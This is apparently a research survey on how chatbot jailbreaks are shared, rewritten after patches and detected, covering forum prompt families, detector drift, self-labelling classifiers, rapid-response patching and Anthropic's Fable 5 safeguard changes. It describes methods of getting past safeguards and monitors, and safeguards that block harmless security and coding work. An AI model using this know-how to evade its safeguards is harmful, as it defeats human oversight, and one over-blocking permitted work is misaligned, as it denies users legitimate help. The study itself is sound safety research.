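The largest measured effect comes from *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), which tested the detectors Pangram and GPTZero on abstracts of published papers. After one commercial tool rewrote the AI versions of these abstracts, each detector missed more than 96% of them. The tool's maker advertises over 22 million users, but nobody outside the company seems to have checked that figure. The result covers only one kind of text and one cutoff score. A stricter cutoff would miss fewer rewrites but flag more human authors.

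In the tests in *Humanized but Still True?* (2026), the two paid tools that were worst at evading detectors also altered facts in 55% and 45% of documents. A freely available model did better on both counts, keeping about 97% of the facts and getting its rewrites past four detectors 73% of the time on average.

Human readers may be harder to fool, but the evidence conflicts. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) finds that these frequent users are accurate and robust at spotting AI text, while Wang and colleagues cite a study in which experienced peer reviewers struggled to tell human writing from AI-assisted writing. The results may differ because experience with chatbots matters more than experience of reviewing.

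Detectors also wrongly flag human writing as AI-written. When NeurIPS ran a detector on 969 submissions in 2026, it gave 28.2% of them the highest possible AI score. When the organisers scored the same papers in passages of 100 words, the share with high-confidence scores fell to 12.7%, a difference of about 150 papers. Honest authors whose work a detector might flag, including people writing in a second language, have the same reason to use a rewriting tool as people who are hiding AI use.

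Rules about AI writing may have had little effect. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison in which AI-assisted writing grew at similar rates in journals with and without a policy. They caution that researchers can't measure the effect without knowing when each journal adopted its policy and what the trend was beforehand. They also found that few studies track a rule, people's response to it, and the next change to the rule in sequence. Researchers would need such studies to judge whether rules and behavior eventually settle.

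### After a refusal

A chatbot user whose harmless request is blocked can reword it, add a reason, split the task into smaller requests, ask another model or give up. Researchers know little about how often people do each.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people each rate 18 responses from an AI system. People were most satisfied with correct answers, then wrong answers, then refusals, even though they recognised that the wrong answers were less accurate. Giving a reason made refusals more acceptable only when refusals were rare. This dissatisfaction with refusals suggests that people have a strong motive to try again. But the system refused because it lacked reliable information, not because the request was unsafe, and the study measured satisfaction rather than what people did next.

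Real chat logs provide a little evidence. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) draws on WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In 138 of 450 labelled conversations (31%), the model said it could not do something. The researchers were studying what users misunderstand about these tools, so this isn't an estimate for chats in general. The count also includes statements about the model's abilities, and it doesn't cover what users did after a refusal.

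Evidence of what users did after a refusal is mostly anecdotal. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports that, among people who sought mental health support from chatbots, some came to accept a refusal, some stopped using the system and one moved from ChatGPT to Gemini. In *The Bypass Vocabulary*, a practitioner's essay without data, Pan describes users who add some context to a refused request, get an answer and pass the wording on to friends. Pan suggests that developers track how often a second attempt succeeds after a refusal. Developers hold logs that could show how users respond, and this count would be a reasonable place to start.

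Ordinary users who give up are especially hard to detect. Someone who asks a harmless question and quits after a refusal leaves the same record as an attacker deterred by the safeguard, so a developer could easily count both as successes.

### How harmless users provide cover

Once harmless users and attackers word their requests alike, a classifier has less information to tell them apart. Suppose a developer can tell only whether a request on a sensitive subject states a legitimate purpose. At first, 30% of harmless requests and 5% of harmful ones state one. The table shows the rule with the lowest combined error rates as people adapt.

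| | Nobody has adapted | Only attackers have | Both have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests that state a purpose | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| Harmful requests that state a purpose | 5% | 80% | 80% |
| Best rule | Block those without a purpose | Block those with a purpose | Block those without a purpose |
| False positive rate | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 5% | 20% | 80% |
| Sum of the two rates | 75% | 50% | 90% |

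Blocking requests at random would give error rates that sum to 100%, so a lower sum means the feature is more useful. When only attackers adapt, the classifier's task becomes easier because their disguise makes them identifiable, as stray punctuation did for spammers. When harmless users adopt the same wording as attackers, the feature becomes almost useless.

The same limit applies to a classifier that reads the whole request. Some set of messages has the largest difference between its share of harmless requests and its share of harmful ones. The classifier's false positive and false negative rates must add up to at least 100% minus that difference. A real classifier uses many features, so one of them becoming useless does much less damage than in the table. But every feature that both groups learn to imitate reduces the difference, and a larger model or more training data can't restore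 it.

Retraining on second attempts doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 90% of blocked requests are harmless, and attackers are twice as likely as other people to try again. Then only 2 in 11 second attempts come from attackers. Labelling them all as attacks would be wrong about four times in five, and labelling them all as harmless would teach the next version to accept the attackers' wording.

ICML could act on its two phrases because honest reviewers almost never write them. A stated purpose is less reliable because harmless users often give one and attackers can easily copy it. A developer can instead ask for something harder to copy, such as proof that a security researcher has permission to test a system. Harmless users then have to pass a check before they get an answer, and some of them will give up at that point too.

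## How jailbreaks are found, shared and replaced after a patch

Rewording a harmless request gets a user one answer, but a universal jailbreak works for a whole class of blocked requests, so whoever finds one can post it for strangers to use with their own questions. Posting it also lets the developer find it, which makes a patch more likely.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, followed this process through ChatGPT's first year. They collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on three Reddit forums, six Discord servers and three websites, and in two public datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly from the posters' tags. Three people then labelled a random sample of 400 prompts and nearly always agreed with each other.

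### From first post to mass use

Most people who posted jailbreaks seem to have been amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared one, 79% did so only once. But 28 accounts kept refining and reposting for more than 100 days. The busiest account, on Discord, released 36 jailbreaks in 250 days and soon moved on from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

Much of the testing happened in public, in comments about whether a prompt worked. One try is poor evidence because a model's answers vary. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), nearly one prompt in five got both the lowest and the highest possible score within ten tries, so a commenter who tried such a prompt once could honestly report that it worked or that it failed.

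Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreaks into 131 families by similarity of text, and about nine in ten families were small. On average, a small family involved two accounts, reached two of the 14 sources and lasted 42 days, while a large one involved 24 accounts, reached seven sources and lasted 208 days. The researchers suggest that people copy and vary a prompt that works and quickly drop one that doesn't. That is plausible, but the lifetimes measure only the time between the first and last posts. People can keep posting a prompt after it stops working, or keep using one that nobody posts any more.

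The oldest large family of jailbreak prompts appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums about a month later. Jailbreaks tended to reach websites last, on average 23 days after Reddit or Discord. From September 2023, however, more than 75% of newly shared jailbreaks were shared on websites. Some users had begun to offer a jailbreak and a model together as a service, so people who would never have looked for a prompt could use a jailbreak.

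### What the votes on JailbreakChat record

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, used votes on JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, to track individual prompts. People submitted prompts, which were posted after a brief check. Logged-in users voted for prompts that worked and against those that didn't, and could change their votes at any time. The site ranked prompts by votes for minus votes against, so the most popular were also the easiest to find.

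The researchers recovered 188 archived copies of the vote counts, dated from 26 February to 27 December 2023, and kept 76 universal jailbreaks. Votes don't measure use, so they had to guess how people chose prompts. They assumed that half of users were novices, who pick a prompt in proportion to its net votes, and half were experienced, who pick in proportion to how fast it is gaining votes. Under these assumptions, one prompt after another grew to dominate during the year and then gave way to the next.

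Suppose the site lists only two prompts. The old one has 1,000 net votes and gains no more, while the new one has 100 and gains 20 a day. Novices would choose the old prompt ten times in eleven, and experienced users would always choose the new one. The old prompt would still account for 45% of use. A patch lowers that share only if users come back to vote the prompt down, and many probably don't. A prompt's votes are therefore likely to fall some time after it stops working.

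The reconstruction also leaves out how each prompt gained votes, because Piet and colleagues treated the day of its highest net vote as the day it appeared. This simplification matters less for their purpose, which was to test detectors on a realistic stream of attacks. The two groups also disagree about dates, since Shen and colleagues say the site stopped updating after May 2023. Both accounts could be right if new prompts stopped arriving while people kept voting.

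### Why some finders keep quiet

A finder who publishes gets votes, attention and help from people who improve the prompt, but probably shortens its life. Say the jailbreak is worth v to the finder for each day it works, would last L days in secret and l days in public, and publication brings a reward R. Keeping quiet pays when

v(L − l) > R.

Someone who wanted one answer, or who enjoys the puzzle, gets almost no value from a jailbreak after the first day, so a little recognition is reason enough to post it. Someone who uses it every day has more to lose, because posting it could lead to a patch.

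Shen and colleagues found some direct evidence of hoarding. One family of prompts that began on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. In the messages, posters asked other members not to put the prompts on public platforms, where they might be detected.

Such secrets are harder to keep in larger groups. If each of ten members has a 0.1% chance of leaking a prompt on any given day, the chance that it is still secret after 142 days is about 24%. With one member, it would be 87%. Studies of public prompts can't include jailbreaks that never leak, so they probably miss some of the longest-lived ones.

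Someone who finds a jailbreak can also tell only the developer. Some companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. The 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) came from Anthropic's bounty programme, government red teams (testers with permission to attack) in Britain and the United States, and academic papers. Experienced red-teamers developed most of them by attacking deployed safeguards. None came from forums, although that partly reflects where the researchers chose to look.

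### Three snapshots of GPT-3.5

Shen and colleagues tested the same jailbreak prompts on three dated snapshots of GPT-3.5 to see how OpenAI's updates affected them. They took five prompts from each of the 11 largest families and combined each with 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, asking every question five times. They also tested 129 prompts from the smaller families. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model answered the question.

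| Snapshot (2023) | No jailbreak | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Small families, average | Small families, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| 13 June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| 6 November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The first column is high because the model readily answered questions on some restricted subjects, such as political lobbying and legal advice.

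The June update changed little, although the oldest families had by then been public for five months. By November, 39 of the 55 prompts from the large families (71%) worked less than a tenth of the time. The test can't show when they stopped working in the 146 days between. Three prompts from smaller families, two from Discord and one from the website FlowGPT, still succeeded more than 80% of the time. OpenAI may have been less likely to notice prompts that fewer people shared, but three prompts are too few to establish this.

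The researchers then attached harmless questions, such as simple arithmetic, to the prompts that no longer worked. The November snapshot refused those too, which suggests that the jailbreak text itself triggered the refusals. The table supports the same explanation. In November, the model answered about 42% of restricted questions when they were asked plainly and about 10% when a well-known jailbreak came before them.

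The plain questions got almost the same results on all three snapshots, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have made the model more cautious about the subjects. More likely, the model had learned to recognise the text of known jailbreaks and refuse any request that came with them, or OpenAI had put a filter in front of it that did so. Shen and colleagues suspect an undisclosed safeguard, but their tests can't show which explanation is right. Either way, few ordinary users would notice, because they have no reason to paste a known jailbreak into a prompt. But the safeguard depends on the jailbreak's wording, which is easy to change.

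### Rewriting a patched prompt

Shen and colleagues used software to reword patched jailbreak prompts. The highest success rate for any prompt rose from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%, and a prompt usually needed fewer than ten rewrites to exceed its patched success rate.

Across all the reworded prompts, the best method averaged only 38.8%, far below the 68.5% in March and slightly below the rate for plain questions. The patch therefore covered many nearby wordings as well as the originals, but an attacker could find the ones it missed with a short search.

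Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) say in *PrompTrend*, citing earlier work, that new variants often appear within days of a patch. They collected 198 vulnerabilities from Reddit, Discord, GitHub and X between January and May 2025 and tested them on nine commercial models. These results can't confirm the claim because they cover one period and don't show how long any one prompt kept working.

In Shen and colleagues' data, shared jailbreaks grew longer, and their length peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updates. Longer prompts weren't significantly more successful, so the growth in length isn't clear evidence of escalation.

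Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) came to a different view in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, which covers more than two million conversations. By measures such as vocabulary and predictability, jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary chats, and they didn't become more complex over time. Harmful replies fell in June 2023 and mostly stayed lower, which the researchers attribute to model updates. They conclude that the usual account of an escalating arms race is wrong, at least for ordinary users.

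Both findings could hold if a few authors write longer prompts while most people write much as before. But the studies also measure different things. Creo and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful when software scored both the user's message and the reply as toxic, whatever the user intended. Shen and colleagues found that only 0.01% of the responses to their oldest large family were toxic in tone. A politely worded answer to a dangerous question would not count as a success for Creo and colleagues, which may be why they found an improvement in June 2023 when the snapshot test showed almost none. Creo and colleagues' trend over time also rests on a single dataset, WildChat.

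### Fixed prompts and fresh ones

In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a set of attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks, using 160 questions that the main AI companies' policies forbid. When GPT-3.5 moved to a new version on 16 February 2024, all but one of the attacks weakened. The update largely stopped the popular prompts from JailbreakChat and most other fixed attacks, but three methods in which a program writes new prompts were relatively stable.

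GPT-4 stayed on one version throughout, and attacks on it became only slightly less successful. This makes it more likely that the update caused the drop on GPT-3.5, rather than a change in how the researchers tested. Success probably fell most for fixed prompts because everyone who uses one sends nearly the same text, which gives the developer a clear example to train on. A program that writes a different prompt each time gives the developer much less to recognise.

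### Taking a jailbreak to another model

Chu and colleagues also tried three of JailbreakChat's top-voted prompts on models from several developers. Most shared jailbreaks targeted ChatGPT, so this tested how well they work on other developers' models.

| Model | No jailbreak | Average of three top-voted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 52% | 93% |
| ChatGLM3 | 38% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 44% | 75% |
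| PaLM 2 (Google) | 47% | 68% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 38% | 40% |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | 31% | 16% |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 39% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 39% | 0% |

The prompts worked well on models from four developers. On Meta's models they did worse than using no jailbreak, as the old prompts did on GPT-3.5 in November 2023. Chu and colleagues suspect that the Llama models react to features typical of jailbreak prompts. Meta can use a public collection as easily as attackers can, so a jailbreak aimed at one company's model can help another company patch its own.

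Newer tests also find large differences between companies' models. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) ran the same 73 prompts, gathered from Reddit, Discord, GitHub and other public sources, on small open models. Excluding timeouts, the prompts succeeded in 49 of 53 runs on Google's model, 36 of 52 on Meta's and 8 of 55 on Alibaba's. In 2025, Gasmi and colleagues likewise reported limited transfer between commercial models.

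Chouldechova and colleagues' warning about comparing rates across studies applies here, because the way success is judged can by itself determine the result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored the same attack responses in more than one way, and one kind of attack succeeded 96.0% of the time by keyword matching but 2.7% of the time when a model graded the answers.

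### Taking a jailbreak to the next version

A developer who releases a new version may have repeated only the safety training, the later stage in which a model learns what to refuse, or may have started again from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) show in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that the difference matters. They started from 75 small models that an earlier project, DataDecide, had pretrained and released, three for each of 25 collections of training text. They then safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, producing 150 models to compare.

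In a comparison of 91 jailbreak templates, the best template for one model was also the best for the other in 67% of pairs when the two models shared a pretraining run. That fell to 27% when the models came from separate pretraining runs on the same text.

Old jailbreaks can still work after a new pretraining run. Chang and colleagues took the most effective 10% of prompts for one model and tried them on another. The prompts worked 99% as often when the two models shared a pretraining run and 93% as often when they didn't. Someone with a stock of old prompts would have a good start on the new model, but would have to retest them to find the best one.

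The models had only a billion parameters, and nobody tried to block particular jailbreaks between one copy and the next. The experiment shows how much changes by chance when a developer retrains a model without patching it. A patch should make old prompts carry over less well than they did in this experiment.

Recent tests of released models mostly suggest that newer ones are harder to jailbreak. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 known methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates generally fell with newer models, most clearly within a model family. But in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the newest of three models was the easiest to break. On the two kinds of attack used against all three, attackers succeeded 2.72% of the time against Fable 5, 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 8.19% against the later Fable 5.1.

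### What automated search leaves to the forums

In the same study, one set of fixed disguises was tried about 50,000 times on each model and succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8 and 17 times against Fable 5. Methods that adapt or try to persuade the model accounted for 94% of the confirmed jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 and 97% of those of Fable 5. Finished prompts collected on a forum are therefore of little use against well-guarded models like these.

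Other systems are less well guarded. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) found that ready-made prompts of the style popularised on early forums still drew the highest average rate of unsafe responses of any kind of attack, 35.7%. This is compatible with the Claude results because the fixed disguises in that study were a different kind of attack, and the benchmark averages over many systems.

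Shared prompts also remain the quickest option. Chu and colleagues treated the time needed to use one as zero, while the automated methods they timed on 2024 models took about 6 to 36 hours to get through the 160 questions. Copying a prompt is the obvious choice for a person with one question and a weakly guarded chatbot.

The forums also supply raw material for automated attacks. Several of the methods that Chu and colleagues tested work by altering human-written jailbreaks. The results resemble one another, which makes them easier to catch. A small detector stopped almost all of these attacks, while four methods that don't start from human-written jailbreaks still succeeded 17% to 34% of the time against eight defences combined.

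If people come to share programs instead of prompts, blocking known prompts will do less, because the next user's will be different. Creo and colleagues found that the ordinary users in their data seldom produced anything elaborate, but they worry that such users could copy an elaborate attack from an academic paper before developers have a defence ready.

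## How well repeated patching of safeguards works

Piet and colleagues point out that retraining a leading language model is so expensive and slow that its safety training is often months behind the newest jailbreaks. In their experiments, they left the model unchanged and updated only a safety classifier that checked each request before it reached the model. The classifier had about three billion parameters, which made it small enough to retrain every week.

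A separate classifier also gives an attacker a second system to get past, because persuading a model to drop a refusal does not disable a classifier that runs outside it. Anthropic made this point in June 2026, when a well-known jailbreaker claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that the demonstration had only overcome the model's own refusals, and that its classifiers against the most dangerous uses work independently of the model. It also said that some of the posted outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information. This was Anthropic's own reading of the evidence.

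### The steps of a patch

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one update to a classifier that learns from written rules about which biology requests to block. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and ambiguous research.

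That update aimed to block fewer requests. A jailbreak patch is developed in a similar way, but it starts from an attack that someone has noticed, and the developer may have only one or two examples of it.

The developer also has to choose a threshold, the score above which the service blocks a request. Lowering the threshold needs no training and catches more attacks, but it also blocks more harmless requests. Retraining can avoid blocking some of those harmless requests because it changes the scores.

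### Nine months without an update

To measure how quickly a classifier goes out of date, Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless WildChat requests dated from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are the stream they simulated from JailbreakChat's votes. The other 900 come from Shen and colleagues' collection, which Piet's team relabelled by hand because many of its prompts were unsuitable for training a detector.

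Researchers trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of data and did not update it. Its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. For comparison, they retrained other copies every week, using labels from either people or the detector itself. The table gives the share of jailbreaks that each detector missed over the whole period, at two thresholds.

| | Missed when 1% of harmless requests are blocked | Missed when 0.1% are blocked |
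|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 1,000 of which are jailbreaks. At the stricter false-positive limit of 0.1%, a detector that is never retrained blocks 999 harmless requests and misses 42 jailbreaks. Lowering its threshold until it blocks 1% of harmless requests would catch 22 more jailbreaks but block about 9,000 more harmless requests. Weekly retraining would catch 39 more jailbreaks without blocking any more harmless requests. In this setting, retraining is a much better response to drift than lowering the threshold.

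### Letting the detector label its own data

Having people label every request each week would be far too expensive for a large service. Piet and colleagues instead use self-labelling, which needs human labels only for the first month. Each week the current detector labels the new requests, and the researchers train the next version on all the data collected so far, treating the detector's labels as correct.

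A detector retrained on its own labels can keep up with new jailbreaks if they change gradually and it is retrained often enough. Suppose a single number measures how far a jailbreak is from those in the starting data, and the detector recognises anything up to 3 units beyond what it has trained on. If new jailbreaks move outwards by 1 unit a month, a detector retrained every two months labels them all correctly and extends its reach each time. A detector retrained every four months misses the attacks from the last month of each period and labels them harmless, so the next version learns to let them through. Both detectors would miss a jailbreak that suddenly appeared 10 units away.

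In the experiments, when the detector started with a month of human labels, retraining it monthly worked as well as retraining it weekly. When it started with only a week of human labels, it was worse at first, and how often it was retrained mattered. At a 0.3% false positive rate, the detector missed 2.7% of jailbreaks when retrained weekly on its own labels and 4.5% when retrained on them every two months, the same as with no retraining. When the researchers retrained it on human labels, it missed 0.2% to 0.4%, however often they did so.

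Cheaper ways of retraining also worked less well. When the researchers retrained only on the half of the data that the detector was least sure about, it missed 2.2% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, about as many as a detector that nobody updated. A model a third of the size did nearly as well as the full one when trained on human labels, missing 0.3%, but it missed 5.4% when trained on its own labels. The researchers ran each variation only once, so small differences between them may be noise.

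Self-labelling may work less well on real traffic. One request in six in this data is a jailbreak, so a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests produces about 20 false labels alongside nearly 3,900 correct ones. At the same error rate, half of the flagged requests would be harmless in the service with 1,000 jailbreaks among a million requests. If the detector labelled its training data at that threshold, the next version would probably block more harmless requests.

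### Attacks that look like nothing seen before

Piet and colleagues built a second system, active monitoring, for the sudden jumps that defeat self-labelling. It checks what a prompt does instead of what it looks like. When the model gives a harmful answer, the system separates the suspected jailbreak from the question it came with. It then attaches the jailbreak to ten other questions, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small model that normally refuses such questions. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the system reports a universal jailbreak. A prompt that works for only one purpose tends to produce the same kind of harm each time and so doesn't reach five.

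Active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, with a 1% false positive rate. The retrained detector did better, but active monitoring needs no training and didn't get worse over the ten months. On two kinds of automated attack that were absent from the data, active monitoring caught 51% and 79% of the successful attempts, while the detector caught 10% and 14%.

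Active monitoring has to wait for a harmful answer, so the first people to use a new jailbreak get what they asked for. It also relies on moderation software, which can miss politely worded harmful answers. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts, who could add new attacks to the detector's training set. In terms of Facebook's four phases, this shortens the time an attack runs unnoticed.

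### Attackers who don't respond

The main limit on these results is Piet and colleagues' stated assumption that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't try to beat it. As in Brückner and Scheffer's email experiments, the people who wrote the attacks had never encountered the detector.

The data also make detection easier because the 3,000 prompts from JailbreakChat use only 76 distinct jailbreaks, each combined with many different questions. On average, each jailbreak appears about 39 times with identical wording, so a detector that misses a new one in its first week can learn it by the second if the label is correct. A detector doesn't have this advantage against automated attacks that never repeat a prompt.

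The experiment shows that lightweight weekly updates can keep up with gradual changes in which shared prompts are popular. It does not show whether they can keep up with someone who tests prompts against the current detector until one gets through. Self-labelling could make that problem worse, because an attack that gets past the detector enters the training set labelled as harmless.

### Learning from one example

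In *RAPID RESPONSE*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) noted that attackers had publicly broken even some of the strongest fixed defences within hours of release. They proposed that developers put more effort into noticing attacks and responding quickly, and tested how well a patch based on a single example of an attack could block similar ones.

The researchers gave the defender one successful example of each of six published attack strategies. A language model then wrote about 1,000 variants per strategy that kept the example's style but asked for different harmful things. The researchers trained an existing safety classifier on these variants and on harmless requests, and set its threshold so that it refused harmless requests at the same rate as before. They tested it as a filter on requests to three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

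The average attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same six kinds, and by a factor of more than 15 on altered versions that the researchers prepared to imitate attackers adjusting to a defence. Most of the benefit came from the generated variants. Across both sets of attacks, training on the observed examples alone left an average success rate of about 12%, and adding the variants lowered it to about 1.3%.

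The classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests after the patch. Peng and colleagues caution that the increase was small partly because they trained and tested the classifier on harmless requests from the same source, WildChat. A developer whose users differ from those in the training data might see a larger increase.

The gap between 240 and 15 is the more useful result for judging repeated patching. It suggests that even a modest change of method lets attackers regain some, though far from all, of the success a patch took away. The comparison may still overstate how well the defence works, because the researchers fixed the altered attacks in advance. A real attacker could keep altering an attack until it worked, and Peng and colleagues accept that someone who knew how the patches were made might design attacks to avoid them.

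They also list other conditions. Somebody has to notice the jailbreak before many people exploit it, and the company has to be able to test and release an update quickly. Most importantly, each failure has to do little harm, which Christiano also required of retraining in general.

### Filters in front of and behind the model

Many jailbreak studies attack a model on its own, but real products often screen both the request and the answer. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried ten published attacks on seven models with six filters added in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. They used 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on matching topics, so that a filter could not do well just by blocking sensitive topics.

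Nearly every attack set off at least one of the filters. With the two strictest filters, usually fewer than 5% of attempts passed the checks on both the request and the answer. Xin and colleagues conclude that earlier studies may have overstated how well these attacks would work in practice.

There may be another kind of overstatement, because they used GPT-4 to judge whether an attack on an unprotected model had succeeded. *How Real is Your Jailbreak* (2026) reports that widely used GPT-4-based judges overestimate attack success by 27% on average.

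The filters look less impressive given their effect on harmless requests. The table shows their results on the requests without jailbreaks.

| Filter | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 77% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3, an OpenAI reasoning model | 99% | 14% |

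PromptGuard, one of the two strictest filters, blocked everything, including harmless requests, so its success against jailbreaks doesn't show that it can detect them. When Piet and colleagues adjusted the threshold of a version of PromptGuard so that it blocked 1% of harmless requests, it missed 13.1% of jailbreaks.

That leaves o3, which blocked one harmless request in seven. The harmless requests, such as a question about the history of a weapon, were deliberately close to forbidden subjects, so the rate in ordinary traffic would be much lower. o3 also took about seven seconds and cost about a cent per case in one of the tests, which is a lot for a check on every message. LlamaGuard was faster and blocked fewer harmless requests, but on GPT-4o, between 3% and 48% of attempts got past it, depending on the attack.

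A developer could run several filters at once, but this would increase false positives. LlamaGuard and o3 together would have blocked between 14% and 20% of these harmless requests, depending on how often both blocked the same request.

These attacks were also mostly designed to beat a model with no filter, so the study measures how a newly added filter performs before attackers have had a chance to respond to it. Xin and colleagues found that attacks whose text looked more like an ordinary request got past filters more often.

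### Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a patch made under unusual pressure. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, available only to selected partners. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) noted that the company had warned months earlier that Mythos could find and exploit flaws in critical software. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead.

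In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it had set the safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Some users may see them trigger more often than that. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that in his first tests the safeguards sent routine defensive work, such as responding to security incidents, to Opus 4.8.

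Researchers at Amazon then reported a way round the cybersecurity safeguards. On 12 June, after learning of the report, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

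Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

The 99% figure is close to the average reduction that Peng and colleagues achieved on attacks of the same kind as their examples, and it is similarly limited because it describes one known technique. Anthropic did not publish a figure for altered versions of that technique, and Peng and colleagues' patches did noticeably worse on altered attacks. Anthropic also did not say how many more harmless requests the new classifier flagged, so outsiders cannot weigh the patch's benefit against this drawback.

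### Was there anything to patch?

Anthropic gives reasons to doubt that the bypass was dangerous. It tested several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that they could identify the same software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Anthropic describes the requests as routine defensive work. It also says that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

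Willison (2026) cites the security researcher Kate Moussouris, who wrote that the requests behind the ban were ordinary bug-fixing and that the export controls harmed American cyber defence. Willison agrees, arguing that coding models are supposed to fix bugs and that security flaws are the most important bugs to fix.

The two sides seem to agree on most of the facts but differ over whether such a bypass calls for a response. The categories Anthropic published in July partly support the critics, since they list debugging and repairing known vulnerabilities as benign uses that the classifiers are not meant to block. By the company's own definitions, at least some of the additional blocks from the new classifier were false positives. The government may have had stronger reasons than either account suggests, but neither account includes them.

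### How a margin grows

Anthropic says it blocks some harmless requests to leave a safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 by how dangerous they look, harmful requests score 70 or more, and a jailbreak lowers a request's score by 15. If the classifier blocks everything from 70 up, the jailbreak lets through harmful requests that originally scored from 70 to 84. If it blocks everything from 50 up, the jailbreak lets through only requests that originally scored from 50 to 64, none of which is harmful.

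Like the stricter cutoff in strategic classification, this protection burdens harmless users, in this case those who score from 50 to 69. Anthropic said that no jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June got past this margin. It expects people to find some more serious jailbreaks, because it thinks making a model completely resistant is probably impossible.

If that is right, the margin worked as intended in June, and the patch protected the margin. Moving the boundary down to 35 will stop the same jailbreak from unlocking anything that scores 50 or more. But it also widens the band of blocked harmless requests from 20 points to 35, and the next jailbreak will unlock requests in the new part of the band. A developer who treats each of these cases as a breach will keep widening the margin.

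Retraining a safeguard on a jailbreak technique is meant to make the technique lower the safeguard's score by less, without flagging more harmless requests. Anthropic did this and still flagged harmless coding requests more often, as one would expect if the technique looked like ordinary coding work.

### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that limited help with developing advanced language models without notifying users. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026).

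Anthropic explained the choice in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on 11 June. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be narrower, so the company could release it quickly with very few false positives. The secret cutoff in the earlier example could be lower for the same reason.

Anthropic abandoned the hidden safeguard within days. It said users should be able to see which safeguards apply to them and why, and made flagged requests switch visibly to Opus 4.8. A spokesperson told Fortune that users might see more false positives as the company refined these classifiers in response to new threats. Openness therefore had a drawback for harmless users too, although the hidden safeguard had reduced trust.

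### Loosening the safeguards again

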